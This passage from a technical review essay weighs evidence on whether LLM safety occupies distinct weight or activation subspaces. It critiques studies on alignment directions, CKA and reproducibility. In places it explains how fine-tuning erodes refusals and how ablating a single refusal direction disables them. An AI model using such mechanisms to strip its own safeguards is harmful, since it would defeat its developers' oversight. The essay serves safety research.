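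This result is weaker evidence that the chosen subspace is special. Projection also makes an update smaller, and a smaller update might have kept the refusals and avoided the damage regardless of its direction. DARE doesn't test this, because its rescaling roughly preserves the average size of the change. Two simple controls would test it, but Zhou and colleagues report neither. One is to project the update onto a random subspace with the same number of dimensions, and the other is to shrink the whole update by as much as the projection does.

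Another of their experiments suggests that size does matter. The model refused less when they kept a smaller subspace, but multiplying the strongest directions by more than 2.5 brought its refusals close to those of the safety-trained model.

The subspace isn't always small, either. Zhou and colleagues set its size separately for each matrix, using an entropy threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, the shares of directions kept in two matrices of the same Llama layer differed by more than 30 percentage points, so the larger share was over 30%. A random subspace of that size would hold over 30% of the energy of any update, including one from mathematics training.

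The paper doesn't measure the overlap between its subspace and a utility subspace, so its claim that the subspace is "isolated" is an inference from benchmark scores. It also offers a proof that the subspace excludes the harmful side effects of safety training. But the proof assumes most of what it needs to show, namely that those side effects have no bearing on safety and therefore can't appear among the leading directions.

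A random control can considerably change how a result is interpreted. Gu, Wang and Mao (2025), in *Improve Safety Training of Large Language Models with Safety-Critical Singular Vectors Localization*, ranked each singular vector of a weight matrix by its safety score minus its utility score. They used the 128 highest-ranked vectors to initialize LoRA safety training. With one training method, CAT, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average utility was 56.6 with ordinary LoRA, 76.8 with the chosen vectors, and 76.4 with 128 random singular vectors. So almost all of the 20-point gain came from starting with the model's own singular vectors rather than from choosing the safety-specific ones.

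The chosen vectors did better on safety, with jailbreaks succeeding 10.2% of the time on average, compared with 15.8% for random vectors. However, the table gives identical results on every attack for the random vectors and those with the largest singular values, which looks like a copying error. With a second training method, ReFAT, the chosen vectors beat the random ones by about one point on both safety and utility.

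### The case against

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* studied whole training updates instead of single gradients and included random controls throughout. It used the base and aligned versions of three Qwen-2.5 models and two Llama models. The leading left singular vectors of each alignment update (the aligned weights minus the base weights) span the candidate safety subspace. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of each aligned model on 20,000 mathematics problems and another on 4,000 harmful questions and answers.

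The first experiment kept only the part of each fine-tuning update that lay inside the candidate subspace. If the subspace were specific to safety, this part should carry much of the harmful training's effect and little of the mathematics training's effect. The experiment compared the candidate subspace with two random subspaces of the same size, one built from randomly selected singular vectors of the alignment update and the other from the singular vectors of a random matrix.

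The candidate subspace held no more of the updates' energy than the random subspaces did. For both kinds of training, the energy-kept ratio rose linearly with the number of directions, as it would by chance. But the same amount of energy had a larger effect on behaviour when it lay in the leading alignment directions. The table shows the results of keeping half of the directions. Accuracy is the share of GSM8K problems solved after mathematics training. Harmfulness is a judge model's average score from 1 to 5 after harmful training.

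| Model | Measure | Aligned model | Leading half | Random selection | Random matrix | Whole update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Accuracy | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| | Harmfulness | 1.55 | 1.92 | 1.78 | 1.74 | 2.09 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| | Harmfulness | 1.47 | 1.81 | 1.62 | 1.66 | 2.16 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | Accuracy | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
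| | Harmfulness | 1.30 | 1.66 | 1.53 | 1.48 | 2.12 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | Accuracy | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| | Harmfulness | 2.80 | 3.51 | 3.37 | 3.34 | 4.07 |
| Llama-2 7B | Accuracy | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| | Harmfulness | 1.74 | 2.61 | 2.09 | 2.15 | 3.41 |

In three of the five models, the leading directions had a larger advantage over random ones for harmful training than for mathematics. The paper's claim that they amplify useful and harmful training equally, from which it concludes that the model is generally sensitive to them, is therefore too strong. In Llama-2 7B, the leading half kept 52% of the rise in harmfulness, while the random halves kept 23% on average, an advantage of 29 percentage points. For accuracy the figures were 60% and 50%, an advantage of 10 points. The advantages for harmfulness and accuracy were 30 and 14 points in Qwen-2.5 1.5B, and 25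 and 9 points in Qwen-2.5 3B. In the other two models they were about equal.

These percentages are rough because the paper rounds accuracy to two decimal places, and for Llama-2 7B a difference of 0.01 is a tenth of the whole gain. Still, the shared directions seem to matter somewhat more for harmful training. The results are far from a clean separation, which would put the mathematics results for the leading half at or below the random level.

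Keeping the leading 99% of directions still lost between 16% and 35% of the rise in harmfulness, even though dropping the weakest 1% should hardly matter. Some of this loss may be due to bfloat16 rounding. The random controls lost similar amounts, so comparing them with the candidate subspace is still fair.

The experiment also provides little evidence about subspaces of the size that Wei and colleagues proposed, because it tested nothing between 1% and 25% of the directions. For Llama-2 7B, that is a gap between 40 and 1,024 directions. With 40, harmfulness rose only from 1.74 to 1.81, so the effect of harmful training doesn't lie in the 40 leading alignment directions, but it could still lie largely in the first 100 or 200.

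### Removing the alignment directions

The second experiment was closer to what a developer would want to do. The researchers trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, and removed the part of the update that lay in the leading alignment directions. They report that harmfulness and mathematics accuracy fell together as they removed more. Removing these directions lowered accuracy faster than removing random ones and lowered harmfulness at a similar rate, so there was no selective benefit.

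The paper's tables for this experiment are hard to interpret because the text describes removing the alignment directions, while the captions describe keeping them. The scores rise with the stated fraction, so it must be the share kept. With half of the directions kept, Qwen-2.5 3B had an accuracy of 0.65 and a harmfulness score of 1.69. The two random controls had an accuracy of 0.64 and harmfulness scores of 1.62 and 1.57. The aligned model had an accuracy of 0.61 and a harmfulness score of 1.47, and the full update had 0.73 and 1.99.

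If the captions are right, the leading half accounts for slightly more of the harm than a random half, and removing it might help a little. According to the text, however, removing the leading half left more harm than removing a random half. Either way, harmfulness never returned to the aligned model's level with accuracy still near 0.73.

Some of the entries may also be wrong. For Llama-2 7B, the harmfulness scores for the leading directions and for the random matrix are identical at all five fractions. The random controls at 1%, 25% and 50% match those from the first experiment to two decimal places, although the training data was different. I therefore put more weight on the first experiment.

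The researchers ruled out two simpler explanations for their results. In the two smaller Qwen models, projection changed MMLU accuracy by no more than about a point, so a general loss of ability didn't cause the changes in harmfulness. The models also refused only 3–6% of harmless requests, so they hadn't begun refusing everything.

The pattern also held for a Llama-3.2 1B model safety-trained with DPO, and for Qwen-2.5 1.5B when the researchers projected one layer at a time.

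### Which updates overlap most?

The third experiment in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* computed the Mode Subspace Overlap (MSO) for each pair of three updates: mathematics training, harmful training and reversed alignment. The last two both make a model less safe, so the researchers expected them to overlap the most if safety had its own subspace. This test doesn't rely on the assumption that the alignment update contains the safety subspace.

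The subspaces changed by mathematics training, harmful training and alignment all overlapped with one another more than chance would predict. The largest overlap was between mathematics training and harmful training. The overlap between harmful training and alignment was not the largest in any layer of any model. The paper shows these results only as graphs, so there are no exact values to compare.

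Differences in training setup could explain the ranking without any reference to safety. The mathematics and harmful updates started from the same aligned weights, and the same researchers trained them with the same optimiser, learning rate and number of passes through the data. The alignment update started from the base model and came from Meta's or Alibaba's own, much longer training. Two updates with the same starting point and training settings may well share more directions with each other than either shares with the alignment update.

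A second version of the experiment partly answers this objection. The researchers made their own safety-trained models by fine-tuning the base models on question-and-answer pairs labelled safe. The largest overlap was then between mathematics training and safety training. A common starting point can't explain that ranking, because the mathematics and harmful updates still had the same starting point and overlapped less.

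But this safety training didn't make the models very safe. The safety-trained Llama-2 7B scored 3.54 for harmfulness, compared with 4.27 for the base model and 1.74 for Meta's aligned version. The smaller Llama scored 3.41, compared with 4.13 and 2.80 for its base and aligned versions. Updates that add so little safety are poorly suited to finding a safety subspace. Their leading directions may mostly reflect learning to answer questions, which mathematics training also teaches.

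Because MSO ignores signs, the experiment also can't show whether harmful training undoes alignment or extends it.

A large overlap between leading directions also doesn't rule out a small safety-specific subspace. Suppose each update has 100 leading directions, and mathematics and harmful training share 30 general-purpose ones. Harmful training and alignment share 20 general-purpose directions and one that controls refusals, which mathematics training does not change. The overlaps are then 0.30 and 0.21. This is the same ranking that the paper found, even though a safety-specific direction exists, because that direction adds only 0.01 to the score.

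The paper also compares the weight updates only with random subspaces. It doesn't report the overlap between two harmful datasets or between two harmless tasks, so it is hard to tell whether the measured overlaps are unusually high or low for fine-tuning.

### Do the two sides contradict each other?

Much of the disagreement disappears once we distinguish "low-rank" from "separate". Suppose a layer's safety update is a diagonal matrix with entries 3, 1 and 0, and its mathematics update is a diagonal matrix with entries 3, 0 and 2. The safety update is low-rank because two of the three directions hold all of its energy. But it isn't separate from the mathematics update, because both have the same leading direction. If we keep only that direction from each, their overlap is 1. Removing it from the mathematics update would delete 9/13, or 69%, of that update's energy.

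The second direction, however, appears only in the safety update. It accounts for just 10% of that update's energy, but if refusals depend on it, deleting it would disable them without reducing mathematical performance.

The results of Wei and colleagues fit this picture. When they deleted the single most important safety direction from each matrix, without protecting the utility directions, the model's accuracy fell from 0.58 to 0.38. The directions most important for refusals are evidently important for almost everything else too. They had to set the utility directions aside before they found a small remainder whose deletion reduced safety but preserved accuracy. Their work therefore supports both overlap and separation, though it is often cited as evidence that safety is separate.

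They also found that the safety and utility subspaces overlapped less in the feed-forward matrices, which process each token on its own, than in the attention matrices. The single-layer test in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* projected each layer as a whole, so it could have missed differences between matrices within a layer.

The two sides also measured different things. A gradient on one short refusal shows which changes to the model would make that refusal more likely. A full alignment update also contains everything else the developer taught the model after pretraining, so its leading directions would probably be general even if refusals depended on only a few separate directions. The spectra from Zhang and colleagues are therefore compatible with all three experiments on whole updates.

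*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* disputes that a small, stable subspace encodes only safety, so that a developer could edit it or protect it throughout training without losing utility. This claim is narrower than the title suggests, since the paper accepts that certain directions strongly control refusals within one fixed model. The claim covers only linear subspaces.

That conflicts with the claim in *LSSF* that the safety subspace is isolated and stable. The conflict is stronger because Zhou and colleagues find their subspace in nearly the same way as Wei and colleagues but don't remove the utility directions, so it probably includes the shared directions whose deletion did so much damage in Llama-2.

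Their good benchmark scores are still possible, because adding a small update along a direction disrupts the model much less than removing the weights' entire component along it. A model may need a direction for mathematics and still tolerate a small change along it. If so, the scores show that the update did not harm utility, without showing that the subspace was isolated from it.

The claim could be tested directly by projecting a mathematics update onto the *LSSF* subspace and onto random subspaces of the same size, then comparing how much of the accuracy gain survives. If the *LSSF* subspace is isolated, it should keep less of the gain than a random one. Neither paper includes this test. On present evidence, the shared-directions account is more convincing, at least for the largest directions.

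Even a separate safety subspace might not protect a model during fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues froze the 48% of Llama-2's weights that scored highest for safety and fine-tuned the rest on harmless instructions from Alpaca. After 10 examples, the model failed to refuse 34% of harmful requests, compared with 53% when they froze nothing. After 50 examples, it failed to refuse 91% in both cases. They suggest that fine-tuning can create new routes around the original safety mechanism without changing the mechanism's weights.

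## What do comparisons of internal representations show?

Weights affect a model's behaviour only through the activations they produce, so some researchers compare activations directly. They may ask how training changed a model's activations on a fixed set of prompts, or whether harmful and harmless prompts produce different activations in one model. The best-known similarity measures can compare two models, but not two sets of prompts.

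### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Activations from two models are hard to compare number by number because the 17th number in one model may have no counterpart in the other. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids this problem by comparing the relationships between prompts. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced RSA in neuroscience in 2008. *Representational maps in the brain* describes an influential application that compared the brain responses of humans and monkeys to pictures of objects.

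Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe the method in terms of distance matrices. If prompt $i$ produces the activations $x_i$ in one model, the distance between prompts $i$ and $j$ is

$$D_{ij} = \|x_i - x_j\|$$

The second model gives another matrix of distances for the same prompts. The RSA score is the correlation between the two sets of distances. Researchers often use a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the distances.

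The usual choice for neural networks is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), from Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Let $X$ be a matrix with one row of activations per prompt, and $Y$ the matrix for the second model. After subtracting the average row from each matrix,

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

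This equals the cosine between the matrices $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, whose entries are the inner products between prompts. It lies between 0 and 1.

Here is an example with three prompts and two-dimensional activations, already centred:

| Prompt | Before safety training | After safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problem | (-2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Cooking question | (1, 1) | (1, -1) |
| Request for a poison recipe | (1, -1) | (-2, 0) |

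Before training, the cooking question and the poison request are 2 apart, and the mathematics problem is 3.16 from each. After training, the two harmless prompts are 2 apart, and the poison request is 3.16 from each. The cooking-mathematics, mathematics-poison and cooking-poison distances change from (3.16, 3.16, 2) to (2, 3.16, 3.16), and the RSA score is -0.5. CKA for the same change is $28/40 = 0.70$.

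With three prompts and this amount of variation along each axis, CKA can't fall below 0.60. The score of 0.70 is therefore close to the minimum, and on its own it isn't evidence that training left the representation largely intact. A CKA score needs a baseline for comparison, just as a subspace overlap does.

Both scores stay the same if we rotate a model's activations or multiply them all by one constant, but they usually change if we stretch only one coordinate. This sensitivity is useful for studying safety because stretching can turn a faint distinction between harmful and harmless prompts into the dominant one. As Kornblith and colleagues point out, a measure unaffected by both rotation and stretching would be unaffected by any invertible linear transformation. It would give a perfect score to two models that differed greatly in how prominent the distinction was.

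Both methods need activations from the same prompts, whether they compare two models or two layers. If $X$ held activations from harmful prompts and $Y$ from harmless ones, the pairing of rows would be arbitrary, and changing the pairing would change the score. Researchers comparing two sets of prompts therefore use subspace overlap or the angles between directions.

### CKA before and after reasoning training

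Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, used CKA to find the layers where training on harmless data disturbs safety. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B and 7B on 10,000 worked solutions in mathematics, code and general reasoning. Both models preserved their reasoning ability, but the share of harmful requests they fulfilled rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in the 3B model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the 7B model. The same training did not produce this combination in Qwen2.5-14B or in two models of similar size from other developers.

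For each layer, they computed the CKA distance, $1 - \text{CKA}$, between the original and fine-tuned models on 300 harmful prompts and divided it by the distance on 300 harmless prompts. They interpreted a ratio above 1 as change specific to safety. The ratio peaked at 2.27 in layer 23 of the smaller model. In the larger model, it was between 1.25 and 1.50 in layers 15 to 19 and between 0.70 and 0.91 in layers 21 to 27.

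The 300 harmful requests are probably more alike than the 300 general instructions, which could also push the ratio above 1. CKA measures change relative to how much the prompts in a set differ from one another, so if training shifts every prompt's representation by a similar amount, the more uniform set will have the larger CKA distance. A difference in spread can't easily explain why the ratio drops below 1 in later layers, unless the relative spread of the two sets also changes there. Repeating the calculation with two harmless sets, one narrow and one broad, would show how much of the ratio comes from spread.

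Centring causes a more serious problem because subtracting the average removes any shift that all the prompts share. If training moves every harmful prompt by the same vector, away from refusal, CKA on the harmful prompts is 1 even if the model has stopped refusing. Zhu and colleagues also measured movement directly, along a direction that separates refusals from compliant answers. In the larger model, the movement was away from refusal in every selected layer and averaged -7.08. In the smaller model, it differed in sign between layers and averaged -0.013, although this model had the higher CKA ratio. Computing CKA on harmful and harmless prompts together would include the shift between the two sets.

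After fine-tuning, a simple classifier could still distinguish harmful from harmless prompts with 98% accuracy. A second classifier, trained to predict whether the model would refuse, did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. The models fulfilled only a fifth to a quarter of the harmful requests, so Zhu and colleagues go too far in concluding that the models recognise harm but no longer act on it.

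### How reliable is CKA?

A low CKA score doesn't necessarily mean that a model behaves differently. In *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026), disturbing 2% of the data points strongly enough brought CKA close to zero, although the other 98% were identical. This happens because CKA squares the entries of $XX^\top$, and the diagonal entries are already each prompt's squared distance from the average. A prompt ten times as far from the average as the others therefore has a diagonal term 10,000 times as large.

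The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an experiment that altered a network's layers until the CKA between them matched preset values, with almost no effect on the network's behavior. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that some pairs of networks compute the same function even though their CKA approaches zero.

A high score can be just as misleading. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) reports that CKA poorly tracks how well networks perform on data unlike their training data, possibly because it is insensitive to moderate differences. A loss of refusals could easily be such a difference.

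The number of prompts matters too. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that standard CKA approaches 1 even for unrelated data when the activations have many more dimensions than there are prompts. For random activations that vary equally in all $p$ dimensions, the expected CKA over $n$ prompts is roughly

$$\frac{p}{n + p}$$

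With 300 prompts, this gives a baseline of 0.87 for the 2,048 dimensions of Qwen2.5-3B and 0.92 for the 3,584 dimensions of the 7B version. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which lowers the baseline by an amount that depends on the layer and the prompts. A debiased version of CKA corrects for the baseline and can be negative. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) shows that the variants of CKA give different values on the same data. Researchers therefore have to specify which one they used.

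### Do harmful prompts have their own subspace?

The last experiment in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* compared the internal representations of different sets of prompts within one model. If models represented harmfulness in its own subspace, the representations of two sets of harmful prompts should overlap more with each other than either does with those of harmless prompts.

The researchers used 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets: MATH (competition mathematics problems), BeaverTails (harmful questions), and ToxiGen (statements about social groups, many of them toxic). They recorded the activations at the last token in every layer, stacked them into one matrix per dataset, and computed the Mode Subspace Overlap for each pair of datasets. They did this for the aligned model, a copy fine-tuned on mathematics, and a copy fine-tuned on mathematics with some harmful examples.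 The main results are averages over layers between 65% and 90% of the way through the network.

All the pairs overlapped more than random subspaces would. Sometimes a harmful set overlapped more with the mathematics problems than with the other harmful set. The pattern was similar when the researchers used earlier tokens, and when they replaced the mathematics problems with harmless prompts from a dataset about refusals. They conclude that harmful prompts have no distinct subspace.

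The description of the method doesn't mention subtracting the average activation before the singular value decomposition. Subtracting it can change the overlap because activations in a language model often share a large component, whatever the prompt. Suppose two harmful prompts have activations $(10, 1, 0)$ and $(10, -1, 0)$, and two mathematics problems have $(10, 0, 1)$ and $(10, 0, -1)$. The first axis holds 99% of the energy in both sets. With a threshold of 90%, we keep only that axis from each, and the overlap is 1. If we subtract each set's average first, the harmful prompts vary only along the second axis and the mathematics problems only along the third, so the overlap is 0.

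The random baseline does not correct for an average activation shared between the sets. For one direction out of 2,048, the baseline is 0.0005, but a shared average alone could produce an overlap of nearly 1. At higher thresholds, the calculation includes more directions and the average matters less. The finding that all sets overlap more than chance is therefore weak evidence of shared processing, particularly at low thresholds. This objection does not apply if the code centred the activations.

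BeaverTails questions and ToxiGen statements differ in both format and subject, and the leading directions may mostly reflect these differences. A fairer test would use pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the request is harmful. It would also report the overlap between two halves of BeaverTails, to show how high the score can go for prompts of the same kind.

### A small direction can control refusals

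An overlap test could miss the most important direction even if it is done correctly. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses a request. Removing that direction stops the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. They computed this direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful prompts.

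Suppose harmful and harmless prompts vary along exactly the same 100 directions, but every harmful prompt is also shifted by a small, fixed amount along a 101st. Centring each set separately removes the shift, so the overlap is 1. Without centring, the shift may still have too little energy to pass the threshold, in which case the overlap is also 1. Yet a classifier can separate the two sets perfectly using only the 101st direction, and that direction can also control refusals if a later layer responds strongly to it.

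A direction's effect on behaviour depends on both its variance and the weights that later layers apply to it. A direction with 0.1% of the variance that changes the probability of "Sorry" can matter more than one with 10% that changes the choice between two synonyms.

For this reason, the paper's conclusion that safety is "not linearly separable" doesn't follow from overlapping subspaces. Zhu and colleagues trained a linear classifier that separated harmful prompts from harmless ones almost perfectly. The experiment in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* better supports a narrower claim, that the directions along which activations vary most are not specific to harm. Comparing prompt sets by their leading subspaces can't show whether the refusal direction is unique to safety or stays the same through further training.

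### Angles between directions

If a single direction can matter this much, comparing individual directions makes more sense than comparing large subspaces. Zhu and colleagues compared the direction that separates refusal from compliance with the one that separates correct from incorrect reasoning. They first whitened the activations, rescaling them to vary equally in every direction. The cosine between the two directions was negative from layer 10 onwards in the smaller model and from layer 4 onwards in the larger one, with an average size of about 0.13.

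They interpret this as a small but systematic downside of better reasoning. However, the correct solutions were reference answers, while the model wrote the incorrect ones, so their reasoning direction may partly separate human-written text from model-written text. Computing the direction from the model's own correct and incorrect answers would avoid this problem.

Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, compared directions inside individual attention heads. They trained a linear classifier on each head's activations to distinguish, for example, harmless answers from harmful ones, and ranked the heads by the classifier's accuracy. They then took the heads in the top 15% for two values at once and measured the angle between the two directions. The average angles, in degrees, were:

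| Model | Harmlessness and helpfulness | Harmlessness and honesty | Helpfulness and honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8 | 93.8 | 83.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.9 | 94.4 | 83.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.7 | 87.2 | 79.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.1 | 88.6 | 79.0 |

Heads in these models have 128 dimensions, where random directions are typically within about 5 degrees of perpendicular. The harmlessness and helpfulness directions are therefore clearly related and partly aligned. If safety and utility simply conflicted, they would point in partly opposite directions. Kim and Lee similarly found positive gradient cosines between preference objectives, and the same explanation may apply here. The harmlessness labels come from people's choices between two answers and the helpfulness labels from ratings, so both directions may partly represent well-written answers.

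Ma and colleagues suggest that harmlessness and honesty conflict in only a small subset of heads, where the angle exceeds 90 degrees. But the median angle is above 93 degrees in both Llama models, so more than half of the shared heads exceed that threshold. Most of these angles are so close to 90 degrees that the excess is little evidence of conflict.

90 degrees isn't always the right baseline for the angle between two directions, as an experiment on a different subject illustrates. In *When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 300 unsafe instructions for robots, 113 with openly harmful wording and 187 that were dangerous only because of physics. For each group, they trained a classifier to separate it from safe instructions, and the angle between the two classifiers' directions was 76.3 degrees. To get a baseline, they repeatedly shuffled the 300 instructions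 into random groups of 113 and 187 and trained two new classifiers each time. The angles between these classifiers' directions averaged 60.4 degrees, with a standard deviation of 1.6.

The random groups contained the same mixture of instructions, so their true directions were the same. The classifiers' directions still differed by 60 degrees because each classifier was trained on a limited sample in a space with thousands of dimensions. The baseline for the 76-degree angle is therefore 60 degrees rather than 0, and the 16-degree difference is good evidence that the groups differ.

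The angles Ma and colleagues report need a similar reference point. They could split the harmlessness data in two, train a classifier on each half, and measure the angle between the classifiers. If that angle were 60 degrees, the 64 degrees between harmlessness and helpfulness in Llama-3.1-8B would make the two values almost indistinguishable on those heads, whereas if it were 10 degrees, 64 would indicate related but clearly different directions. The smaller angle seems more likely for harmlessness, which had over 49,000 training examples, because their datasets are larger and each head has fewer dimensions.

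In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, harmlessness and helpfulness shared 86 of the roughly 154 heads in their top 15%, compared with about 23 expected by chance. Part of the excess arises because the useful heads for both values tend to be in the middle layers.

### Shared neurons in reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) used a baseline that takes layers into account in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. They started from small GPT-2 and SmolLM2 models and trained reward models on helpfulness data, harmlessness data, or both. A reward model scores answers according to human preferences, and developers use the scores to train a language model. The reward models trained on both kinds of data often did worse than the specialised ones.

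For each specialised model, the researchers selected the 10% of neurons (individual units in the feed-forward layers) with the highest average activation on that model's own kind of data. They then divided the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one, which gave about 50%. Random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer as the selected sets gave 30%, so the distribution of neurons across layers alone explains a good part of the overlap but not all of it.

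This baseline doesn't account for neurons that are highly active on almost any text, which both reward models inherit from the same pretrained model. Selecting neurons by average activation would put such neurons in both sets, even if they had nothing to do with either objective. The shared average causes the same problem in the subspace experiment. Selecting a third set of neurons on neutral text would show how much of the 50% overlap comes from such neurons.

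Their next experiment measured effects on behaviour. They set groups of neurons to zero in the models trained on both objectives and recorded the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Neurons set to zero | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | -10.0 | -4.4 |
| Harmlessness only | -1.2 | -0.8 |
| Helpfulness only | 0.0 | -0.8 |

The shared neurons clearly matter, but so would any neurons that are generally active. The groups also differ in size. If two equal-sized sets overlap by 50% on this measure, the shared group is twice as large as each of the others.

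To test whether the objectives compete over these neurons, Tanwar and Atanasova copied activations from each specialised model into the combined one. They scored each task +1 if the two transplants changed accuracy in the same direction and -1 if in opposite directions. On harmlessness tasks, the shared neurons averaged -0.50, compared with 0.38 for random neurons. This is the best evidence in the study that the same neurons carry incompatible information. On helpfulness tasks, the averages differed little (-0.04 and 0.09), so the conflict appears mainly in judgements about safety. All the models were small, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and none generated text as a chatbot does.

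### When counts and cosines disagree

Counting shared units can also miss a close relationship. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026) examined whether the parts of a model associated with safety are entangled with the parts that identify the language of a prompt. The paper didn't test mathematics or coding, but its method is relevant here because answering in the user's language is a basic form of utility.

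The researchers used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. For every layer and language, they selected the five features most associated with harmful answers (the safety features) and the five most associated with that language (the language features). They compared the two sets using Jaccard overlap and decoder cosine. Jaccard overlap is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. Decoder cosine is the average of each safety feature's highest cosine with any language feature.

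For Hindi in the late layers of Qwen2.5-7B, the Jaccard overlap was only 0.09 but the decoder cosine was 0.57. The measures can differ this much because the Jaccard overlap counts only identical features as shared. For example, the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.9, 0.44)$ have a cosine of 0.9 but add nothing to the Jaccard overlap if they are separate dictionary entries. For several languages in Gemma-2-9B, the overlap was zero while the cosine was between 0.08 and 0.13. The highest of five random cosines would be about 0.02 in a model of this size, so even these low values are above a simple chance baseline.

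Upadhyaya and Sikdar then removed the five harm features while the models answered in Hindi. The share of the text in Hindi dropped substantially in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, where the cosines were 0.52 and 0.54, but hardly changed in Gemma, where the cosine was 0.04. The proportion of fully fluent answers was 76% in Llama, 79% in Qwen and 95% in Gemma.

Another experiment removed features associated with harmless answers in Vietnamese and replaced Vietnamese harm features with Chinese ones. Here the cosine is between the safety features of the two languages:

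| Model | Jaccard overlap | Decoder cosine | Fall in share of text in Vietnamese (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.11 | 0.22 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.43 | 0.81 | 61.3 |

Both the cosine and the Jaccard overlap put the models in the right order, so this experiment doesn't show that the cosine is the better predictor. Two smaller experiments both had a Jaccard overlap of zero, with cosines of 0.09 and 0.16, and the one with the higher cosine had the smaller loss of the target language (3.4 points against 5.7). This evidence, from a handful of interventions in three models, supports a rough distinction between strongly and weakly entangled features, but not the use of the cosine to predict the size of a side effect.

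## Are the measurements reproducible, and do they predict what is lost?

A developer might use these metrics to decide which weights to protect, or which to leave alone during safety training. This only works if repeated measurements pick out roughly the same weights and higher scores predict a greater loss of safety or utility. Only a few studies have tested either requirement.

### Do different datasets find the same safety region?

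*Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested four published approaches to finding a "safety region", a set of weights that controls a model's safety. The first approach scores individual weights by how much removing each one would change the loss (SNIP) or the layer's output (Wanda). SafeNeuron selects whole rows or columns of a matrix, NLSR selects weights in a LoRA adapter trained for safety, and SafeLayer selects a block of consecutive layers.

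They ran each method on several calibration sets of harmful requests. For every method except SafeLayer, they used ten sets: the set from the method's original paper and nine samples from one larger collection. They measured agreement as the number of weights (or rows and columns) in all ten regions divided by the number in at least one. They then removed everything the same method selected on harmless instructions and measured agreement again. The ranges cover different models and cut-offs.

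| Method | Agreement across ten datasets | After removing the utility region |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

Li and colleagues conclude that current methods don't reliably identify a stable safety region. That is fair, but agreement across ten sets is a strict measure, and it can be low even when the regions share most of their weights. Suppose each region has 100 weights, of which 80 are in all ten regions and 20 are unique to that region. The agreement is only $80/(80 + 200) = 0.29$, the value for the top 1% of SNIP weights in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The regions could also have as few as 31 weights in common and give the same value, if the other weights were each in nine of the ten regions. Ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have almost no weights in common,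 so the methods clearly find something repeatable.

The drop after removing the utility region is more informative. If the utility region contained the same share of the common weights as of the unique ones, removing it would leave the agreement unchanged. If it instead contained 40 of the 80 common weights and none of the unique ones, the agreement would fall to $40/240 = 0.17$, close to the measured 0.18 for SNIP when the utility region is the top 2%. So the most reproducible part of a safety region seems to be largely weights that also matter for ordinary instructions. The part specific to safety depends much more on the dataset. Li and colleagues used only one utility dataset, so it is unclear whether utility regions are any more stable.

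The order in which they added datasets also mattered. Each sample in this test had 200 requests, and nine of the samples were almost identical in meaning on average. With SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, agreement appeared to settle as they added these nine, and the last one reduced it by only 3.3%. When they added the original authors' dataset last instead, agreement fell by 23.7%. Agreement had therefore appeared to settle partly because the nine samples came from one source.

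When each dataset covered a single type of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime, the regions found by SNIP and by Wanda overlapped more between datasets with similar meanings (correlations of 0.51 to 0.77). For SafeNeuron, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28.

SafeLayer failed at an earlier stage, because Li and colleagues could not reproduce its method for finding where the safety layers end. They did confirm on all ten datasets that the middle layers begin to distinguish harmful from harmless requests, as the original paper had reported. But the method for finding the end point relies on counting refusals of harmless requests. The original code for this was unavailable, and their own version gave different end points for different datasets.

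### How much do repeated training runs agree?

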